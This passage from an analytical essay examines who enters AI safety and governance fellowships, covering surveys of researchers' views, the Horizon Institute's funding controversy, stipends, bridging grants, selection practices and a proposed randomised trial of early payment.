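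Safety researchers appear much more worried than the others and nearly unanimous about the off switch, but there were probably only seven of them, since every average in their column is a whole number divided by seven. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had also been ERA fellows, and ERA paid for the survey. The survey can't show whether they applied to ERA because they were already worried, ERA chose them because they were worried, or they persuaded one another during the fellowship.

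Severin Field distinguishes broadly between people who see AI as a tool that its users can control and people who expect it to act as an agent with drives of its own. He suspects that many sceptics don't know the safety literature. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. This fits his explanation, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about overseeing it.

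In a small experiment, he gave each participant one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, while the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. The passages made no clear difference to people's views. A five-minute reading is a weak test of what a ten-week fellowship or two years on a forum might do, but the result doesn't support the idea that a little information would remove the disagreement.

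### From views to research

People with different views may still do similar work, because money and supervisors also affect what they study. Bo and colleagues examined this for human research, meaning studies that collect data directly from people through interviews, surveys or experiments. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly from a conference that brings the two fields together.

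Researchers rated how useful different methods are for studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of human skills. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions that use it, rated human research 0.74 points above other methods for serious, current risks. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers and 0.24 points weaker among governance researchers, though the governance difference could be due to chance.

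Researchers from different disciplines mostly agreed on how serious the risks were. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the risks were closer in time. So training seems to affect how people study a danger more than which dangers they take seriously. A governance fellowship that admitted only computer scientists might produce many benchmarks and few interviews with people affected by AI systems, even if its fellows cared about those people as much as anyone. However, the survey doesn't compare researchers by family background, and its findings about discipline may not apply there.

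Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more human research than they were doing. They rated the barriers on a scale from 0 to 4, giving lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and a preference for avoiding such research only 1.3. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 per paper. A funder could therefore change what researchers study without changing who enters the field.

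Two of the interviews show how people can hold back their own interests. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared mainly about benchmark results planned to "shoehorn in" topics the student considered important, while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A researcher in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". Her gender affected her choice of topic by pushing her towards the same work as the men around her, an influence that counting women's research topics would miss.

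Something similar could happen to fellows. A fellow whose stipend ends in six weeks needs her mentor's reference, so she has a reason to choose a project the mentor will like, while someone with nine months' savings can disagree at less risk. A shortage of money could therefore narrow the range of work even among people who have already got in. One way to check this inference would be to compare fellows' proposed projects with their finished ones and see whether the changes vary with how much savings they had.

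### A community that teaches its own newcomers

People who enter the field with different ideas may also come to agree. In a 2024 study that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They looked at online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that the community's social life and its research reinforce each other.

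Their example is a computer science student who joins a university group, reads about the future of AI and follows debates on the forums. The discussions persuade her to choose a career reducing AI risks. She goes to work at an AI company and keeps reading research on the same forums. At each step, the people who help her career also influence which problems she considers important. Prizes can have the same effect, because they reward answers to questions the organisers have chosen.

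This suggests that admitting a wider range of people might not widen the range of views for long. A nurse and a software engineer could arrive with different concerns and, after a year of the same courses, forums and mentors, write similar memos. They might agree because they had both found good arguments, or because disagreeing had lost them invitations and references. The study describes how ideas spread, but doesn't measure how many people change their minds or why.

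Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is unusually uniform. Critics of AI safety's insularity often come from AI ethics, which concentrates on documented harms such as discrimination. But in a network of more than 6,000 papers, those in each field connect mainly to others in the same field, and the ties between the two fields are fragile.

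### Open Philanthropy's money and Horizon's fellows

The best-known dispute about views in AI governance concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government and think tanks. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows and their wider network would draw attention to long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. Fortune (2023) summarised the report as an account of covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

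Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, responded to this criticism a few weeks later in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for its first class, but Zwetsloot said he had run it independently from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. Horizon also had other donors, and it left fellows and their hosts to decide what to work on. Some fellows had interests beyond a distant AI catastrophe. One had helped to run a federal programme that gave out free Covid tests and masks, and others worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa.

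Horizon also removes much of the financial barrier to entry. In 2023, most fellows received $105,000 a year, with a stipend for health insurance, and recent graduates received $70,000. Someone without savings could live on this for the one or two years of a placement. Through the same funding, a congressional office gets a full-time specialist without using its own budget, and the donor helps decide who can afford to work there.

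The arrangement continued after Bordelon's report. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published in late 2025, counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Good Ventures, which belongs to the couple who finance Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation. Horizon's other donors are weak evidence of its independence if it couldn't easily replace its largest one.

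The article concentrates on export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. One fellow worked in support of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the agency that administers them. After hosting a fellow, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

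The Washington Examiner also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who calls it a conflict of interest for Horizon's fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. In its defence, Horizon says that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology and that hosts direct the fellows' work. Hosts also direct the work under the programme's current terms, as Binghamton University presents them. Fellows choose which offices to approach, and most receive several offers.

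This defence addresses the suspicion that Horizon or its donors instruct fellows, but a donor can have influence without instructing anyone. If Horizon's applicants worry more about AI catastrophes than other technical experts do, offices will hear more about catastrophes even when Horizon selects only for skill. The matching process makes the fellows' effect harder to judge, because a senator who already favours export controls may choose a fellow who agrees with him. National security conservatives also support the controls for reasons unrelated to effective altruism, so Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow.

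A better test would compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that wanted one but didn't get one. Researchers could examine both groups' bills, letters and hearing questions from before and after the placements. Horizon could also publish an anonymous survey of its applicants' and fellows' views on AI. The evidence that fellows disagree with one another comes mostly from an unnamed source close to Horizon, although some fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI or oppose heavy regulation.

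The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* extends the criticism to journalism. It also lists articles critical of AI companies in The Argument, an outlet that published them after receiving $1 million from Open Philanthropy. The grant was for coverage of economic growth and related policies, and the outlet might have run the same articles without it.

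In September 2026, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a senior Pentagon official called the movement's ideology dangerous, according to Forlini. The administration opposes new AI regulation, and Forlini reports that attacks on the movement serve to discredit wider worries about AI. These officials see effective altruists as a threat to American AI, while the critics in Bordelon's report feared that the same network would help the leading AI companies.

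Because of this hostility, a fellowship or conference that reassures an AI safety employer may alarm a hiring manager in a Republican administration. Applicants who want to keep both options open might leave a university effective altruism group off their CVs, or avoid joining one. If conservatives are especially likely to stay away, the attacks could narrow the movement's range of political views further.

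### Programmes for conservatives

Forlini cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 70% leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Many people in AI governance don't belong to the movement, but a programme that finds applicants through effective altruist networks will probably meet fewer conservatives than one that recruits from Congress.

Some organisations recruit conservatives directly, as FAI does for its fellowship. Several of Horizon's hosts are also conservative, including the Heritage Foundation, a think tank. In July 2026, the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). The campaign doesn't train people for jobs, but it may create work for conservatives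 who already have the skills.

Recruiting more conservatives would widen the range of views on taxes, religion and the size of government, but it might not do so on AI. Public First Action wants conservatives to support safeguards, so a Republican who joins its campaign will probably agree with a left-wing safety researcher that companies need them. The two could still disagree usefully about whether a federal agency, the courts or the states should enforce the rules. Someone who thinks the safeguards are a mistake would add a different kind of disagreement, but a programme built to promote them has little reason to hire that person.

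### The case for shared assumptions

A small field also gains from agreement. Colleagues who accept that advanced AI could be dangerous can design an audit or draft a bill without first arguing about whether it is. Mentors can supervise a three-month project only if the fellow accepts enough of its premises to start work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk freed themselves of academia's baggage by building their own institutions, but may also have lost some of its strengths.

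Many experts dispute the premises of AI governance, so the field is only partly comparable to an infectious disease institute, which doesn't need to employ people who doubt that germs cause disease. In Severin Field's survey, 43% of respondents agreed that people overstate AI's catastrophic risks, although 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Colleagues who all accept a disputed premise are less likely to notice if it is wrong.

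How much agreement is useful probably depends on the job. A team that tests whether AI models can help someone make a pathogen can work well even if everyone on it thinks the threat is real. A think tank that advises a government on whether to regulate at all needs someone who will argue the other side, or at least outside reviewers who will.

Programmes can also recruit people from many backgrounds who think alike. The ten fellows in Cape Town's first cooperative AI programme came from eight countries, but all had chosen to apply, so they presumably agreed that the subject mattered. If a programme took the applicants with the highest risk-ranking scores from every country, it would get people of many nationalities with very similar answers. And people with similar backgrounds can disagree. Most of O'Donovan's respondents were men with doctorates, yet no single worry accounted for more than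 11% of the answers.

Background may affect which problems people notice more than which one they call their greatest worry. Someone whose family relied on welfare payments might see at once that an automated benefits system gives claimants no way to correct a mistake, but still name misinformation as their greatest worry in a survey. To test this, a think tank could give the same draft policy to reviewers from richer and poorer families, matched for expertise, and count the problems that only one group found.

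## What would widen entry, and at what cost?

A programme that wants a wider range of fellows can change what it pays, where they work or how it chooses them. Each change helps different people. A graduate who can't cover a deposit may need only an early payment, while an experienced editor with savings but no contacts needs a reviewer who will judge the work itself. Of these changes, only paying people before the job starts has good evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from teaching.

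### Paying earlier, more or for longer

Paying sooner costs very little. Coffman and colleagues estimate that Teach For America's extra loans cost it $186 in interest for each additional teacher from the neediest tenth, assuming everyone repaid on time. In *Liquidity for teachers*, Coffman, Conlon and colleagues followed the same applicants for longer. The neediest had $241 on average in their current accounts and owed $6,500 on credit cards. The extra money's effect on finishing the two-year programme was 85% as large as its effect on starting it.

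Some people who didn't get the extra money found another way into teaching. Each additional $100 raised the share of the neediest who were teaching anywhere by 1.17 percentage points in the first year, 0.70 in the second and 0.44 in the third, though the third-year difference could have been chance. So early money may partly help people who would have got in later without it.

A fellowship could pay $3,000 of a $21,000 stipend a month early. At 5% interest, this would cost about $13 per fellow, plus any advances kept by people who never came. Such losses are a real risk, since about a quarter of the Teach For America applicants didn't turn up on the first day of school.

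Higher stipends go to every fellow, including some who would have come for the old amount. GovAI's latest $3,000 rise in Washington would cost $60,000 for 20 fellows. No programme appears to have published its acceptance rates before and after a rise. MATS pays its fellows $5,000 a month and houses them, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

BlueDot Impact has changed its small grants in a way that should help people with little cash. Under its earlier terms, set out in *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, it reimbursed course participants for expenses but typically didn't pay for their time or childcare. It now offers up to $20,000, which can cover time and living costs, and decides in about five days. It has awarded $4.3 million in 1,362 grants, an average of about $3,200.

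Larger grants can pay for the months between programmes. The 84 awards in BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* total $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. Applicants need evidence of recent action, but achievements in another profession can count, which helps people who had no time to volunteer. Recipients can't keep a job, even a part-time one, and must return any unspent money if they find full-time work. BlueDot doesn't require financial need. It can't send money to 23 countries, including India and China, so many of the people for whom moving is hardest can't receive the grants.

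### Four hundred unpaid places

SPAR offers part-time remote research projects, including some in policy and biosecurity. Kairos, the non-profit that runs it, reported more than 300 participants in *SPAR Part-Time Contractor*. Its 2026 job advertisement, *SPAR Research Manager*, gives more than 400 participants, 130 mentors and 2,000 applicants per round. SPAR therefore accepts roughly one applicant in five, while MATS made offers to 5.7% of a similar number of applicants.

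Early in 2025, SPAR paid neither participants nor mentors, which is partly why it can take so many people. Projects can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing, according to SPAR, but that money doesn't cover living costs.

SPAR's spring 2026 round lasted 13 weeks, and it expected most projects to take five to 20 hours a week. At that rate, 400 people would work 26,000 to 104,000 hours in total, and paying them $25 an hour would cost $650,000 to $2.6 million. The lower sum, which would pay all 400 for five hours a week, would also cover GovAI's Washington stipends for 31 people working full-time.

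Remote positions don't require a visa or a room in London. A lawyer in Nairobi with a full-time job could manage five hours a week, but twenty would be harder for a working parent. SPAR accepts applicants from undergraduates to mid-career professionals and doesn't require research experience. It offers little to biologists who want laboratory training, because it rarely accepts projects with laboratory work.

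SPAR could pay only the participants who need the money. If one participant in ten received $25 an hour for ten hours a week, 40 people would get $3,250 each, for a total of $130,000. Nobody has compared the later careers of SPAR participants and paid fellows with similar skills, so it is unclear how much the full-time programmes gain by taking fewer people.

### Changing how programmes choose

Paying for work tests helps applicants who would otherwise lose paid hours. GovAI already pays applicants for its test. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* describes one applicant who spent seven hours on a work test for Astra, another AI safety fellowship, and five on a research assessment. At $25 to $45 an hour, the rate Kairos offers its part-time contractor, paying for those 12 hours would cost $300 to $540 per applicant, or $30,000 to $54,000 for 100 finalists.

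The contractor job is an example of a short contract. It is remote and open to people worldwide, and would pay $3,000 to $5,400 for ten hours a week over 12 weeks. Emily Marais, the web designer who volunteered for two AI safety groups, could have shown the same skills on a contract like this without giving up paid work. The employer would also have learned whether to hire her. No published work compares the people who enter through contracts with those who enter through volunteering.

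Shared applications save much time only if programmes share the longest parts. Astra and MATS coordinate on references, and applicants can reuse some of their material. But the shared coding test took up only two of the 17.5 hours spent on the Astra application. Programmes could save applicants more time by accepting one another's work tests, though one bad day could then hurt an applicant's chances at several programmes.

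Better rejections mainly help people who lack contacts and don't know what to try next. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter, including one for people who are overqualified. Horizon's Career Accelerator invites its strongest rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington, gives them $400 in credit for application reviews and puts them on talent lists. Many other programmes recommend BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. None of these programmes appears to have measured whether a better letter leads more people to reapply. Careless rejections can do harm, as when one fellowship's email revealed the names of everyone it had turned down in that round.

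Hiding applicants' names and universities takes little work if the form stores them separately. It may reduce bias, but it doesn't remove financial barriers. The gap between women and men did not visibly change in MATS's first partly blinded round. GovAI leaves references until after the work test, which probably helps applicants without contacts more than blinding does.

### What $600,000 buys

Suppose a funder has $600,000 for people entering AI governance in Washington. A fully paid three-month place costs $30,000: GovAI's $21,000 stipend plus an assumed $9,000 for staff, office space and travel. This may be too low, as MATS budgeted about $40,800 for each extra fellow in 2026. A part-paid place costs $15,000, with the same overheads but a $6,000 stipend. A bridging grant of $12,000 supports someone for four months after a fellowship, which is how long Ruth's search took.

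Everyone in the example spends $3,000 a month and pays no tax. The last three rows show how long each person could look for work after the fellowship. The figures for the bridging grant apply to someone who finishes the fellowship with their savings intact.

| | Fully paid place | Part-paid place | Bridging grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the budget buys | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Search time with $15,000 saved | 9 months | 4 months | 9 months |
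| Search time with $5,000 saved | 5½ months | 3 weeks | 5½ months |
| Search time with nothing saved | 4 months, if the stipend comes early enough | Can't accept the place | 4 months |

If 40% of good applicants have $15,000 in savings, 30% have $5,000 and 30% have nothing, the 20 fully paid places would go to about eight, six and six people from these groups. The 40 part-paid places would go to about 23 people with $15,000 and 17 with $5,000, and the programme would have to make about 57 offers to fill them. Organisers who counted only the people they trained would think the part-paid programme twice as successful as the fully paid one. It would reach more people with $5,000, but they would have only three weeks to find a job, and it would reach nobody without savings.

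Bridging grants reach the most people but create no new places, so they work only if other programmes provide the training. They also help people without savings more than those who have some. On the earlier assumption of one successful application a year, a grant covering four months gives someone with no savings a 28% chance of finding a job before the money runs out. For someone with $15,000, the same grant raises the chance from 34% to 53%, a gain of 19 percentage points.

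Paying according to need would fund more places with the same budget. If every fellow received $6,000, plus $10,000 if they had $5,000 saved or $15,000 if they had no savings, everyone could afford a four-month search. The average place would cost $22,500, so the funder could pay for 26 places instead of 20 without changing the mix of fellows. But applicants would have to disclose their finances, including debts.

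### Coefficient Giving's 2026 round

Funders can also widen entry by supporting organisations that recruit different people. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes Coefficient Giving's first open call for programmes that help people move into careers it considers high-impact. Coefficient Giving awarded about $13.1 million through the call to 28 organisations, an average of $467,000 each, and expected its other funds to support up to 16 more.

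The funder wanted to reach people in low- and middle-income countries. It also wanted to reach mid-career and senior professionals, because much of the existing support is for students. One grant went to Escape the City, which helps people leave jobs in consulting, finance and technology. Another went to LabSocial, which trains mid-career professionals in Latin America to start organisations. A third pays for African professionals to take a remote, part-time master's degree in health economics at the University of York.

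Coefficient Giving received 474 applications, having estimated only a 25% chance of receiving more than 40. It had also expected most of the applications worth funding to come from programmes like effective altruism's own, but many of the strongest came from well outside that network, including several from organisations it hadn't known about. The most common type of grant was still for career advice and went to programmes linked to effective altruism, but most of the money went to fellowships and placements.

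This result suggests that a funder who relies on familiar networks can badly underestimate what exists outside them. But the applicants were organisations, so it isn't direct evidence about individual outsiders who want to work on AI governance. Global health and development was the most common focus among the grants tied to particular causes, and none of the recipients that Coefficient Giving names is an AI governance fellowship.

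Coefficient Giving hasn't yet reported who entered new careers through these grants. It judged some of the programmes by how many career moves they could produce for the money. A programme can improve that figure by choosing people with savings, who need less help, unless the funder excludes people who would have moved anyway.

### The case for keeping entry hard

Ryan Kidd, who leads MATS, thinks many operations roles in AI safety don't require a deep commitment to the mission, but that leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it. MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for operations roles, so it will reject many capable people whatever test it uses. If persistence shows who cares most, an employer might reasonably want a demanding hiring process.

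Mentors are also scarce, and raising stipends doesn't increase their number. According to SPAR, mentors often have more strong applicants than places. This shortage is a good reason to limit the number of fellows, but it doesn't justify choosing those who can afford to wait.

Leaders in the field who attended a February 2026 summit on existential risk saw a shortage of people more than of money. Memos that attendees wrote for the event described talent as the main constraint, and the organisers reported broad agreement on this. This is weak evidence of what employers in general think, because the guests came largely from one part of the AI safety community. Attendees also answered a survey about risks and priorities, and 59 agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. One respondent wanted more effort to attract experienced people who could lead organisations, which is a different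 shortage from a lack of applicants for fellowships.

If talent is scarce, the case for paying people to enter is stronger. *The Bridge*, an early BlueDot Impact plan for transition grants, described the main bottleneck as getting the right people to commit fully, not funding, and proposed giving those people money. Grants could help because even when an organisation has enough money, the person it wants to hire may not be able to afford the transition.

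The invented figures below, for 200 equally skilled applicants, show how unpaid work could select for savings as well as commitment. They are based on the assumptions that savings make people much more likely to last six months without pay, and that pay attracts more people who are less committed.

| Applicants | Start | Finish six unpaid months | Finish a paid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, with savings | 50 | 40 | 40 |
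| Committed, without savings | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Less committed, with savings | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| Less committed, without savings | 50 | 2 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 67 | 120 |

The unpaid months raise the share of committed people from 50% to 75%, as defenders of hardship would expect, but they raise the share with savings more, from 50% to 82%. The paid test raises the share of committed people to 67% and leaves the share with savings at 50%. It would give employers 53 more people to assess than the unpaid months do, which matters if reviewers are short of time. But employers would also keep 80 committed people instead of 50, which should matter more in a field short of talent.

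### A trial that a fellowship could run

A fellowship could test the value of extra support by offering it at random to people it has already admitted. This is less drastic than choosing fellows by lottery, an approach whose benefits Kidd has questioned, because it wouldn't change who is admitted. If there isn't enough money for everyone in need, random selection is also a fair way to allocate the support.

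Applicants would first report their savings, debts, dependants and help from family on a form that only an outside researcher could read. Half, chosen at random, would then get $3,000 of their stipend a month early, and the rest would get the usual terms. Detecting a rise in acceptances from 61% to 73%, about the size of the effect at Teach For America, would take roughly 480 people in financial need. Paying 240 of them early would cost about $3,000 in interest.

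No single fellowship has that many admitted applicants in need. If a quarter of those admitted were in need, a programme that made 126 offers a round, with three rounds a year, would take five years to reach that number. Together, the 20 or so research programmes could reach it in about a year. A trial of bridging grants would be harder, because each grant costs far more. If 50 of 100 fellows in need received grants, researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 28 percentage points in the share who found jobs.

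The researchers should record:

- whether each person accepts the place, and why not if they decline;
- whether they arrive and finish, since only 9% of the Teach For America applicants declined but many more never started;
- marks from mentors who don't know which fellows received extra support;
- how many months pass before a steady salary, and how much debt the person takes on;
- where everyone works one, two and three years later, including those who declined.

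The last item matters because people without the extra support may catch up, as some of the teachers did. Coffman and colleagues had seven research assistants search public profiles for 13 months, and they found information on 6,036 of the 7,295 applicants. A fellowship could avoid much of that work by asking applicants for permission to contact them later.

This trial would miss anyone who never applied because they assumed they couldn't afford to. To reach them, a fellowship could email everyone who had finished BlueDot's course and mention early payment and bridging grants in a random half of the emails. It could compare how many people from each half applied, and ask the applicants about their savings and their parents' education.
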